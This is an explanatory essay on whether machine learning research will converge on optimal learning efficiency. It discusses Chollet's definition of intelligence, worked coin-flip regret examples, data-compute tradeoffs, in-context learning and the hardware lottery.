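# Will machine learning converge on an optimal learning efficiency?

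## What it means for learning to be optimally efficient

In machine learning, where programs improve through examples and practice, learning efficiency is how much skill or predictive accuracy a system gains per unit of data or computation. A program that can tell oak leaves from maple leaves after ten photographs uses data more efficiently than one that needs ten thousand. Researchers have been making their methods more efficient for decades, and some, including François Chollet, who designed the ARC reasoning puzzles, expect AI research to approach optimal learning efficiency over time. This claim is called the convergence thesis. A stronger version allows for leapfrogging, in which a laboratory reaches near-optimal methods without first improving the current ones step by step.

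### From data to skill

A learning system turns experience into something that can predict or act. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguishes the learning system from the "skill program" it produces. When a network is trained to play a video game, the training procedure is the learner, and the trained network, frozen at the end, is the skill program. A very inefficient learner can produce a superb chess program. Chollet also points out that developers can raise skill with unlimited training data or by building in knowledge of the task, so a high score alone is poor evidence of efficient learning. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a stated range of tasks, given what it started with, what it experienced, and how far the test differs from the practice.

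A learner's inductive bias, or prior, is what it assumes before seeing data, and every learner needs one. In an example from Chollet, a program must label points on a line as True or False after seeing that −0.75 is False and 0.15 is True. One of the shortest rules that fit both points, "True if above zero", labels −0.1 False. A program that copies the label of the nearest known point labels it True. Both fit the data perfectly. True is correct in Chollet's example, but the two points alone don't determine that, and on another problem the short rule would be right. A bias that suits the problem lets a learner generalise from very few examples.

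Learning efficiency can be measured by how few examples or actions a system needs to reach a given level of performance (sample efficiency) or by how few arithmetic operations it needs (compute efficiency). A 2020 OpenAI analysis measured compute efficiency by tracking how much less computation later image classifiers needed to reach the same accuracy. Data is harder to count than operations. Language researchers count it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that two collections with the same number of tokens can differ a great deal in diversity, redundancy and quality.

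Today's large language models learn in two stages. In pre-training, a neural network, essentially a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, processes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The lower the probability it gave to the token that came next, the larger the penalty, or loss. Gradient descent then computes which small change to each parameter would have reduced the loss, makes all those changes at once, and moves on to the next batch of text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the steps that led to good scores more likely. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes models trained this way to work through a long chain of thought before answering.

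### Paying for data with computation

A laboratory can often improve sample efficiency by using more computation, because one pass over a text does not extract everything that can be learned from it. The laboratory can train on the text again, use a bigger network, or train several networks and pool their predictions. It has a strong incentive to try, because each year the stock of web text grows by about 3%, while the computation that laboratories use for pre-training grows fourfold.

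Those growth rates come from Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), who tested in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how far extra computation can make up for limited data. They fixed the training text at 200 million tokens and put no limit on computation. The usual recipe of more passes over the text and more parameters soon stopped helping because the networks overfitted, matching the training text so closely that their predictions on unseen text got worse. They prevented this with much stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters small, at up to thirty times the customary setting. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks then did better than enlarging a single one. They estimated that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two measures combined. That figure is only approximate, because it extrapolates to infinite computation from networks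 of at most 1.4 billion parameters. Part of the gain is available with limited computation, however. When they trained one small network to imitate a group of eight, it kept 83% of the benefit of grouping.

Repeating text can substitute for fresh text only up to a point. A common rule of thumb, which *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) restates, is that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, and that the gains then fade quickly. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fits a formula in which a corpus of D tokens, however often a model repeats it, is worth at most D × (1 + R) fresh tokens. R shrinks as the model grows and as the text becomes more plentiful relative to the model. With the paper's fitted constants, R is about 4 for a model of 600 million parameters with twenty tokens of text per parameter, so repetition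 could make that corpus worth at most about five times its size in fresh text.

In reinforcement learning, the two measures can rank the same methods in opposite orders. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared training with 64 attempts at each mathematics problem and with 5. The model improved much faster per problem with 64 attempts, but early on it improved more per arithmetic operation with 5, a difference that narrowed later. Using 64 attempts is therefore better when problems are scarce, though starting with 5 is probably better when chips are.

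### Predicting a coin

A learner is optimal if no other learner can beat it on a stated class of problems within a stated budget of data and computation. The word "optimal" is meaningless unless both the class and the budget are specified. A coin example shows this and is simple enough to work out completely.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and before each flip a predictor states a probability for heads. Its penalty for each flip is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the side that came up. That is 1 bit if the probability was 50%, 0.15 bits if it was 90%, and 3.3 bits if it was 10%. Language models train on the same kind of penalty. The total penalty is very nearly the length in bits of the file that the predictor could compress the record of flips into. Koolen (2026) explains this connection in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 13*.

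A predictor's total loss in bits is a bad measure of learning by itself, since nobody can predict a fair coin. It should be compared with the loss from the best fixed bias, chosen in hindsight. If 700 of 1,000 flips came up heads, a forecaster who had said 70% every time would have lost 881 bits. Regret is the predictor's additional loss above that figure, which comes from having to learn the bias.

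The oldest method is Laplace's rule, from the eighteenth century. It estimates the probability of heads by adding one to the number of heads so far and dividing by the number of flips so far plus two. If 1,000 flips all land heads, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, and so on up to 1000/1001. The product of these probabilities is 1/1001. A forecaster who had given heads a probability of 100% throughout would have had zero loss, so the rule's regret is log₂ 1001, or 9.97 bits. Gopalan and Joseph (2014), in *Lecture 6 Scribe Notes*, prove that no other sequence of 1,000 flips gives the rule a higher regret.

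The Krichevsky-Trofimov rule adds a half to the count of heads, where Laplace's rule adds one, and divides by the number of flips so far plus one. On a run of 1,000 heads, its probabilities are 1/2, 3/4, 5/6, and so on up to 1999/2000. Their product is very close to 1/√(1000π), about 1 in 56, so the regret is 5.81 bits. *Alpha-NML Universal Predictors* (Bondaschi and Gastpar, 2022) shows that a run of heads is the worst case for this rule too.

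How much lower could any rule go? The mathematician Yuri Shtarkov found the exact answer in 1987. Take each possible sequence of 1,000 flips and write down the probability that its own best bias, chosen in hindsight, would give it. Those numbers add up to far more than 1, because every sequence gets a bias made to measure. Grouped by the number of heads, k, the sum is

Σ C(1000, k) × (k/1000)^k × (1 − k/1000)^(1000 − k), for k from 0 to 1,000,

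where C(1000, k) is the number of sequences with k heads. It comes to about 40.3. A real predictor has to commit in advance, and its probabilities for all the sequences must add up to 1. On at least one sequence, then, it must fall short of the hindsight figure by a factor of 40.3 or more. Dividing every hindsight figure by 40.3 spreads the shortfall evenly, and any other choice does worse somewhere. Peter Grünwald gives the proof in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*. The minimum is log₂ 40.3, or 5.33 bits. Koolen's approximation for long sequences, ½ log₂(1000π/2), gives 5.31.

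| Rule | Regret if all 1,000 flips are heads | Regret if 500 are heads |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 9.97 bits | 4.66 bits |
| Krichevsky-Trofimov | 5.81 bits | 5.31 bits |
| Shtarkov's optimum | 5.33 bits | 5.33 bits |

On an evenly split sequence (right-hand column), Laplace's rule beats Shtarkov's "optimal" predictor, as it does for any sequence with between roughly 110 and 890 heads. Shtarkov's predictor is optimal only in the worst case, and someone who expects coins to be roughly fair has little reason to care about the worst case. The rules differ in their inductive bias. Laplace's rule treats every coin bias as equally likely beforehand, while the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule gives extra weight to very lopsided coins. That extra weight is still slightly too small at the extremes, which accounts for the rule's remaining half-bit excess. Takeuchi and Barron, in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret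 by Bayes Mixtures* (2024), remove this excess for long sequences by shifting still more weight to the extremes.

The class of problems matters far more than half a bit. Suppose the flips alternate strictly between heads and tails. The best fixed bias is 50%, which gives a loss of 1,000 bits, and the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule has a loss of 1,005. The rule does almost as well as the best fixed bias, but both miss an obvious pattern. A predictor that keeps one tally for flips that follow heads and another for flips that follow tails has a loss of about 12 bits for the whole sequence. However, using a wider class makes predictions somewhat worse on problems that don't need it. On an ordinary coin, the two-tally predictor's loss is a few bits higher than the simple rule's, because it has to learn two numbers instead of one.

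Shtarkov's predictor requires the number of flips, here 1,000, in advance, and Gopalan and Joseph note that the number of terms in its sum generally grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For coins, 1,001 terms suffice because only the number of heads matters, but richer problems often have no such shortcut. The Krichevsky-Trofimov rule needs only two running tallies and no fixed end date, so it is arguably the better learner once computation is taken into account, despite its half-bit disadvantage.

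### The claims inside the convergence thesis

For coin flips, the convergence thesis already holds in full. There is a provable optimum, a computer can calculate its value, and a one-line rule comes within half a bit of it. Learning in general is much less settled, and there the thesis combines several claims that can fail separately.

The most basic assumption is that an optimum exists. Estimating a coin's bias means learning a single number, but nobody has defined the full class of things a person or a machine might need to learn. Solomonoff induction, the best-known attempt to cover a wide enough class, weighs every computable explanation of the data but cannot itself be computed. If the best learner depends on the class and the budget, research might converge on several optima, or on none.

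If there is an optimal learning efficiency, any estimate of how far current methods are from it has to be indirect, because nobody can write down Shtarkov's sum for English prose or for learning to drive. One option is to compare how much experience the methods need with how much people need. If current methods are within a factor of ten of the limit, little improvement remains, but if they are a factor of a million away, most of it is still to come.

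Whether research is closing the gap to optimal efficiency is a separate question. Methods can improve every year and still level off early, at an effective limit where further improvement is possible but not worth the effort. Leapfrogging, or skipping intermediate methods, requires a better method that doesn't depend on them. For example, someone who knows the formula for the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule can use it without first using Laplace's rule. A near-optimal general learner might likewise be a short idea that someone could find directly, or it might be the sum of thousands of small improvements that each depend on earlier ones.

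The consequences depend on all of these answers together. A laboratory that suddenly reached near-optimal learning alone would have a large advantage over its rivals, at least for a while. If the whole field approached the limit over decades, better learning methods would gradually stop setting competitors apart, and the advantage would go to whoever had more data and chips.

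## The case that AI research is heading for the optimum

Chollet stated the convergence thesis most directly in a Y Combinator podcast episode of 27 March 2026, *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*, where he called a trend towards optimality inevitable. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can learn whatever a person can.) He also doubted that AI in fifty years will still be based on today's stack, the layers of training and tooling that laboratories have built around large language models.

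Chollet complained that language models are an inefficient way to build AGI. This is milder than his position in 2024, when the host of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* introduced his arguments as reasons why language models won't lead to AGI at all. The newer claim is harder to refute, because even if language models reach AGI first, a more efficient method could still replace them later. Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of the 2026 episode, reports that he thinks AGI could arrive as early as 2030. But it says he gives only about a 10–15% chance of success to his own company, Ndea, which is trying to replace neural networks with short symbolic programs.

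Why would such a trend be inevitable? The most natural argument combines Chollet's definition of intelligence with some ordinary economics:

1. Intelligence is a ratio of what a system learns to do to what it needed in order to learn it.
2. That ratio has an upper bound.
3. Today's methods fall well short of the bound, and the waste costs money.
4. Competing laboratories remove waste.
5. So methods approach the bound.

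Chollet argues at length for treating intelligence as a ratio, and his definitions imply an upper bound on intelligence, with some caveats. There is decent evidence that today's methods are wasteful. The claim that competition will remove the waste is mostly an assumption, and Chollet provides some of the best evidence against it.

### Intelligence as a ratio

AI researchers have long disagreed about what they are trying to build. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, defined AI in 1968 as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Others, going back to Alan Turing, have taken intelligence to be the ability to learn new things. Chollet sides with the second group. He explains that the first view is tempting because nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, but the same inference fails for a machine.

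Testing a system on many tasks doesn't fix this if the developers know the tasks beforehand, since they can prepare the system for each one. Today's coding agents show how a laboratory can increase a model's skill through practice. A computer can check code by running tests, so a model can practise for as long as the laboratory is willing to pay. In the podcast, according to Summify, Chollet attributed the agents' success largely to this and not necessarily to a better ability to handle new problems.

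His formula is meant to charge a system for everything it was given. It relies on algorithmic complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. Take a task, and let S be the shortest program that performs it to the required standard. If S is 1,000 bits long and a system already contains 200 bits' worth of it, 800 bits are missing. The formula has three main parts, each a fraction of the length of S:

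- **Priors (P)** are the part of S that the system contains before any practice, here 0.2.
- **Experience (E)** is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice. At each step, one counts how many bits the latest data could remove from what is still missing. Data that is irrelevant, or that repeats what the system already knows, counts for nothing.
- **Generalisation difficulty (GD)** is the part of S that would still be missing if one had both the system's starting knowledge and the shortest rule that fits the practice examples. It is zero if that rule also works in the test.

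The earlier example of points on a line has some generalisation difficulty, because the shortest rule that fits the two practice points, "True if above zero", gets the third one wrong. For a single task and a single course of practice, the core of the formula is

score = GD / (P + E).

The full version includes every course of practice that gets the system to the required standard, weighted by probability. It multiplies the result by the skill level and a value for the task, then averages over all the tasks in question.

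Now compare three invented systems that all end up equally good at the 1,000-bit task:

| System | Built in | Received in practice | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 bits | 800 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 200 bits | 3,800 bits | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| C | 900 bits | 100 bits | at most 0.1 | at most 0.1 |

A and B start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, but B needs almost five times as much experience and gets a quarter of the score. B can receive 3,800 bits of relevant information about a 1,000-bit program if it fails to absorb what it receives, or forgets it, because the same information then counts as new the next time. C needs the least practice of the three, so it would rank first if only training examples were counted. It scores lowest because its developers built in nearly the whole solution, leaving little for it to work out.

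Nobody can use this formula to grade a real system, because no procedure can compute algorithmic complexity in general, but the definition can still be useful for designing tests. Chollet's ARC puzzles try to hold prior knowledge roughly constant and keep the test tasks unfamiliar, so that differences in score mostly reflect differences in learning.

A more serious problem for the convergence thesis is that the formula counts information but not computation. A learner that tried every possible program against its data could score extremely well but take billions of years to finish. Chollet replies that one can add computation, time, energy and risk to the definition, and that efficiency with information is the most useful thing for AI research to pursue at present. That is a fair defence of the definition, but laboratories pay for chips and electricity as well as data, so a method that does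 better on Chollet's ratio won't necessarily be cheaper.

### Where the upper bound comes from

The ratio has a ceiling because a learner cannot create information. Barring lucky guesses, if a system contains the 1,000-bit solution, each of those bits was either built in or acquired through practice. The built-in knowledge and the relevant experience must therefore total at least 1,000 bits, which makes P + E at least 1. Generalisation difficulty is at most 1, so the score cannot exceed 1.

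For system A, P + E is exactly 1. It wasted nothing, and no learner with the same starting knowledge and generalisation difficulty could score higher. B scores a quarter of what was possible. C may have wasted nothing either, even though it scores lower than B. A low score can therefore mean that a system learns badly or that it had little left to learn, and better learning methods could fix only the first.

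The argument leaves out small constants that depend on the programming language, and it assumes that the system ends up containing the shortest solution. A real system might perform just as well with a longer and quite different program, and then the argument no longer guarantees a ceiling of exactly 1. Still, the basic point looks sound to the extent that performing a task well requires a certain amount of information about it.

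The argument gives a separate upper bound for each combination of task, starting point and course of practice, and one learner may not be able to reach all of them. Chollet limits the goal to tasks within the range of human experience. He rejects "universality", competence at anything that could practically be tackled in our universe, as an unreasonable aim for AI. Limiting the tasks makes an upper bound more plausible, but the bound then depends on which tasks people care about and how much weight they give to each.

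### How much today's methods waste

Chollet attributes the waste to deep learning's limited ability to generalise. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes deep learning models as big parametric curves fitted to large datasets, and lists difficulty with novelty among their main limitations. A curve that passes through many known points predicts well between them but poorly far away from them. Improving those distant predictions requires collecting more points, which is expensive.

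The 2019 paper places generalisation on a scale. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar task, such as classifying unseen photographs of cats and dogs after training on many similar ones. Broad generalisation means handling situations the system's creators didn't foresee, across a whole area of activity. Chollet's example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 he saw it only in humans and possibly some other species. He described the history of AI as a slow climb up this scale, which is some support for a trend.

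Ilya Sutskever, a deep learning researcher who co-founded OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, made a similar complaint in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a fundamental problem. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said that current models are like the first student, only more so.

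People may seem to learn quickly only because evolution gave them a head start. In Chollet's terms, they need little experience because they have large priors. Sutskever accepted that this could explain sight and movement, which our ancestors practised for hundreds of millions of years. He thought it a much weaker explanation for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. People learn those well too, which suggests that they have a better way of learning. The argument is good but not conclusive, because mathematics might draw on much older abilities, such as a sense of space and quantity.

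Sutskever's remarks support only the claim that there is a lot of waste. If people learn much more efficiently than models, models must be well below whatever the limit is. People might be near the limit or far below it, and the comparison doesn't show whether companies will close the gap. Models have become much more capable since the interview, but that alone doesn't show that they learn more efficiently, because laboratories have also kept giving them more practice.

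A small experiment suggests how expensive the waste could be. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that explain each puzzle, varying its candidates and keeping those that compress the examples best. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's test, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, costing $0.000035. The paper describes this as comparable to the best three scores on the private puzzles in 2025, at less than one five-thousandth of the cost.

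I would be wrong to read that as a 5,000-fold gap in learning efficiency.

The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, and developers can study the public ones. Case and Danger also gave AlexNot hand-made pattern detectors, which Chollet's formula would count as priors. And 13% is a low score. According to Summify's account of the podcast, agents built on language models saturate the same test, and a low cost at 13% is weak evidence about the cost of reaching 90%. Case and Danger don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. When they combined AlexNot with the previous year's winning neural system, the pair scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Still, the experiment shows that a very different method can get some of the same results at almost no cost, which would be surprising if current methods were already close to the limit.

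### Whether competition removes the waste

Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion training a model that answers 100 billion requests, which adds one cent to the cost of each. A method that learns equally well for a tenth of the price would save $900 million. Another tenfold improvement would save $90 million, and the one after that $9 million. Finding each improvement probably doesn't get cheaper at the same rate, so a company that only wanted to cut costs would stop well short of the optimal efficiency.

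The thesis is more plausible if laboratories spend the savings on more training. A tenfold improvement then gives them the equivalent of a $10 billion model for $1 billion, and the next gives them the equivalent of a $100 billion model for the same $1 billion. As long as customers keep paying for more skill, the incentive to improve efficiency doesn't fade in the same way. The growing shortage of web text adds to this incentive.

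Cheaper computation, however, gives users of wasteful learning methods less reason to replace them. In a 2025 talk, Chollet named the falling cost of computation as a main driver of AI progress, according to Summify's *François Chollet: How We Get To AGI*. If chips keep getting cheaper, wasteful methods will become more affordable every year.

Competition also rewards only what customers or judges can see. Chollet's 2019 paper gives the example of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, where the winning models are often too specialised to use on the real problem behind the contest. Similarly, a customer who needs a fixed task done well has no reason to care how the system learned it. Efficient learning is worth paying for when the tasks keep changing or examples are scarce. Much valuable work is probably like that, but the strength of the incentive depends on how much, which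 is an open question.

Chollet has also argued that competition made things worse. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeats his remark that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". He argued that OpenAI's success led the leading laboratories to stop publishing their best research and drew nearly everyone into working on language models. Competition could have this effect because a laboratory that starts again with an unproven method will fall behind for years while its rivals improve the one that works. Each laboratory therefore has a reason to stay with language models, even if all of them suspect that something better exists.

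In the 2026 podcast he suggested that other approaches could produce comparable breakthroughs with the same investment, such as genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions. This is hard to check because nobody has spent that much on them. If he is right, language models lead the field partly because they have had more money, and competition is a poor guide to which method is most efficient.

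None of this refutes a forecast about the next fifty years. A delay of ten years still leaves forty, and investors may become more willing to try other methods if progress on language models slows. But a field can improve forever without getting near the limit. Suppose methods reach 1% of the possible efficiency today, and each new generation closes half of the remaining distance to 2%. Efficiency rises to 1.5%, then 1.75%, then 1.875%, but never passes 2%, even though each improvement might be profitable.

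To rule that out, the argument must also assume that somebody can always find another worthwhile improvement until methods are close to the bound. Chollet's best reason for believing this is his suspicion that the core of an AGI would fit in fewer than 10,000 lines of code that draw on a large store of knowledge. A small team might be able to develop a program that short even if the large laboratories never looked for it. If the core turns out to be long and messy, the case for inevitability is much weaker.

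## Two rival forecasts: deep learning gets there by itself, or the field settles for less

Chollet expects research to approach optimal learning efficiency, with something else replacing deep learning along the way. Someone could agree that research will converge but see no need for a replacement, because neural networks may already be learning how to learn efficiently. A pessimist could reject both of Chollet's predictions, because laboratories compete to beat their rivals this year, and a method can do that while falling far short of the optimum.

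### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for staying with general methods like deep learning is historical. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. In chess, most researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with learning from self-play added. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained detailed knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

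Sutton thinks researchers keep repeating the mistake because expertise helps at first. Suppose an expert-built program starts with a score of 25 on some test and a general program starts with 0, and each tenfold increase in computation adds 2 points to the first and 10 to the second. After three increases the expert-built program still leads, 31 to 30, but after four it trails, 33 to 40. A researcher whose project ends before the fourth increase will see only the expert-built program in the lead.

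Sutton therefore recommends building in only "meta-methods", procedures for discovering the world's complexity. He names search and learning as the two techniques that seem to scale without limit.

This supports deep learning less than it might seem to. The bitter lesson counts against additions like the hand-made pattern detectors in AlexNot, but not against Chollet's preferred alternative, because looking for short programs that explain the data is a form of search. The lesson is also about which methods work best once computation is abundant, and those needn't be the most efficient. In the example above, the general program gets less out of its computation until the crossover.

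Sutton does not think that language models have learned the lesson either. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he agreed that they use massive computation, but said they also depend on human knowledge, the supply of which will run out once they have used all the data on the Internet. He expects systems that learn from the consequences of their own actions to overtake them. A language model learns what a person would say. In Sutton's view, it has no real goal, so it cannot find out during normal use whether it said the right thing.

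Patel replied that learning from text first lets a model get some answers right, which gives reinforcement learning something to reward. He added that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because the consequences of a step can be computed, whereas the physical world has to be learned from experience. He accepted that a laboratory could start with human knowledge and then move to more scalable learning, but said that in practice researchers have always become locked into relying on human knowledge. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel accepted several of these criticisms but still described imitation and reinforcement learning as complementary.

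Patel seems to have the stronger argument about where to start, because a system that began from nothing could attempt Olympiad problems for years without a single success to learn from. Sutton's complaint that language models don't learn on the job is harder to dismiss, since their parameters normally stay fixed once customers are using them.

### A learning method that nobody wrote

A model with fixed parameters can still learn in one sense. Given a few examples of an invented code in its prompt, a language model will often continue it correctly, which researchers call in-context learning. This suggests an answer to Chollet, which is that gradient descent might produce a model that learns efficiently even if gradient descent itself does not.

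Coin flips show how this could happen. Suppose a laboratory generates millions of short records of coin flips, choosing a new bias for each record with every bias equally likely, and trains a network to predict the next flip. Memorising a bias doesn't help, because the next record will have a different one. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the prediction with the lowest average loss is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 67%, which is Laplace's rule. If the laboratory includes the right proportion of more lopsided coins, the best prediction becomes 7.5/11, or 68%, which is the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule. Nobody has to program either rule, because training pushes the network towards whichever one suits the data. The network can then apply that rule to a new coin without changing its parameters.

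Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that a network with the lowest possible average loss over a range of tasks must predict as a Bayesian learner would. Such a learner weights each task it might be facing by how common that task was in training and how well it fits the data so far. No other learner adapts faster on average over those tasks. If a task makes up one in 1,024 of the training sequences, the learner's loss on it is at most log₂ 1024, or 10 bits, higher than if it had known the task in advance. The result assumes that the network is large enough to represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it.

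*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) tested how close real networks come to optimal prediction. The researchers trained five kinds of network, in three sizes each, on several sources of artificial data. In one source, the chance of each symbol depended on a varying number of the symbols just before it. (The two-tally coin predictor handles the simplest case.) An exact optimal predictor exists for such data, so the researchers could measure how far each network fell short. The largest transformer, the type of network behind most language models, matched the optimum on sequences of 256 symbols. The largest LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, came close.

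In a more ambitious experiment, the researchers tried to approximate Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable ideal that considers every possible program. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output. Since they couldn't calculate the ideal loss, they calculated an upper limit on it from the program behind each sequence, with its redundant instructions removed. All the networks achieved a lower loss than this limit, but the limit is loose, so they may still be some way from the ideal. Transformers trained on these programs also did slightly better on unfamiliar tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

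The transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, while LSTMs performed best. The optimal rule works at any length, so the transformers had learned something that only resembled it. Each network also had to train on 64 million sequences, about 16 billion symbols, before it could adapt to a new source within 256 symbols.

Whether that is efficient depends on what counts as the learner. If the learner is the finished network, the 16 billion symbols are part of its priors, much like the head start people get from evolution. The symbols count as experience if the learner is the whole training process, which then looks extremely wasteful. A laboratory that trains a network once and uses it a billion times has good reason to care mostly about the finished network, but it still has to pay for the training.

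Language models are further from the ideal than the small networks in these experiments. A Bayesian learner that gives heads a 67% chance now must expect to give it 67%, on average, after the next flip, because its current estimate should already include any change it expects. Falck and colleagues found that leading language models systematically broke this rule. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of training, which practical models don't reach.

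### Why a huge network can still prefer simple answers

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that bigger networks don't necessarily need more data, although Chollet's description of deep learning as fitting big curves to large datasets suggests that they do. Suppose we fit a curve that can use powers of x up to the fifteenth, but add a penalty that grows with the power. If the points lie on a straight line, the penalised fit is a straight line. If they follow something more complicated, the fit uses higher powers only as needed. Wilson tried this on three problems of varying complexity, and at every amount of data the penalised curve did at least as well as both a quadratic and a fifteenth-power curve without the penalty. Wilson calls this preference for simple answers a soft inductive bias because it doesn't rule out complicated ones.

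Large neural networks seem to have a similar preference even though nobody adds it deliberately. Wilson cites evidence that, after training, larger networks can be compressed into smaller files than small networks can. A standard bound shows why this matters. Let K be the size of the compressed network in bits and n the number of training examples. With 95% confidence, the error rate on new examples from the same source exceeds the training error by at most

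√((K ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n).

With 50,000 examples, the bound on the gap between training and test error is about 8 percentage points if the network compresses to 1,000 bits and 26 points if it compresses to 10,000. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so a billion-parameter network can generalise well from limited data if it finds a simple solution. Wilson considers it still an open question why larger networks favour simple solutions more strongly.

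The history of network design gives this view some support. Researchers used to build different networks for images, text and tables, but have increasingly replaced them all with transformers. Convolutional networks, which were designed for images, have a built-in rule that shifting a picture should shift the network's response. Wilson reports that trained transformers can follow this rule more closely than convolutional networks do, although nobody built it into them.

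However, the bound applies only when new examples come from the same source as the training data. Chollet is mainly worried about tasks where they don't, so Wilson's argument works better against the claim that large networks overfit than against the claim that they handle novelty badly.

### Good on average, bad on rare tasks

A network can be very close to the ideal predictor on average and still do terribly on an unusual task. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) worked out how badly it can do.

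Suppose the training data are strings of zeros and ones, and one task makes up one in a million sequences and has an opening that no other task shares. An ideal learner would lose at most about 20 extra bits in working out which task it faced. A nearly ideal network might recognise everything else but guess blindly for 10,000 symbols after that opening. Each guess would add at most one extra bit of loss, and only in one sequence out of a million, so the average loss would rise by at most 0.01 bits per sequence, which a laboratory watching the average would hardly notice.

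Li and Teng prove that this pattern is general. Averaged over the training tasks, the extra error is about as small as the gap in average loss, but on a single task it can be as large as that gap divided by the task's share of the training. Under Solomonoff's weighting, each extra bit in the shortest program for a task halves the task's share, which doubles the possible extra error. This is a worst case, and real networks may do much better, but it explains how a network can have excellent average scores and still fail on rare problems.

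The obvious remedy is to train more on rare tasks. If the task in the example made up 1% of the training, a gap of 0.01 bits could account for only one blind guess. Laboratories can do this for any task they think of, but it only gives the model more practice, and it won't help with a task that nobody foresaw. Genewein and colleagues note that no prompt can make even an ideal predictor perform a task entirely outside the training distribution.

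Making networks more general doesn't guarantee that they will converge on optimal efficiency either. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* proves that no universal search system can be faster than another by more than a fixed factor, but that factor could be a million. There is a good case that deep learning is approaching optimal efficiency on the kinds of task its training covers, but the case is much weaker for unfamiliar tasks.

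### The hardware lottery

The more pessimistic forecast is that research will never get near the optimum, because the field often doesn't adopt the best method. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title phrase for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is deep learning, which lost out for decades. By the end of the 1980s researchers had most of the necessary algorithms, including backpropagation, which works out how to adjust every layer of a network. But ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. Progress came when researchers began using graphics chips developed for video games and animation. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year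 later another team managed the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Current hardware suits deep learning better than it suits newer ideas. Hooker's example is capsule networks, which were meant to keep better track of how the parts of an image fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips designed to multiply tables of numbers. Suppose a new learning method needs a tenth of the arithmetic, but existing chips do that arithmetic at a twentieth of the speed. The method would cost twice as much to run, so it would lose to the old one. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once, whereas most language models write one token after another. If chipmakers design only for transformers, a method that is better in the long run might never get efficient hardware.

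Building a suitable chip takes time and money. In 2020 Hooker estimated that a new generation of chips costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and noted that a chip pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore prefer to build for methods that many customers already use.

The chips a laboratory already owns make another training run with the old method relatively cheap, so they affect its choice of method even though, in theory, the money spent on them shouldn't. To use a new method, the laboratory has to pay for new chips and programming tools, and its engineers have to rediscover the many small adjustments that make training work.

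Laboratories also tend to spend their savings on larger models, which raises the standard for newcomers. A newcomer whose method is five times as efficient as the usual one would still fall behind if an established laboratory made the usual method ten times cheaper and used the savings to train a model ten times as large. Laboratories can keep building larger models even when the extra size brings little benefit. Hooker points to two versions of the image classifier Inception, where nearly doubling the parameters raised accuracy by less than two percentage points.

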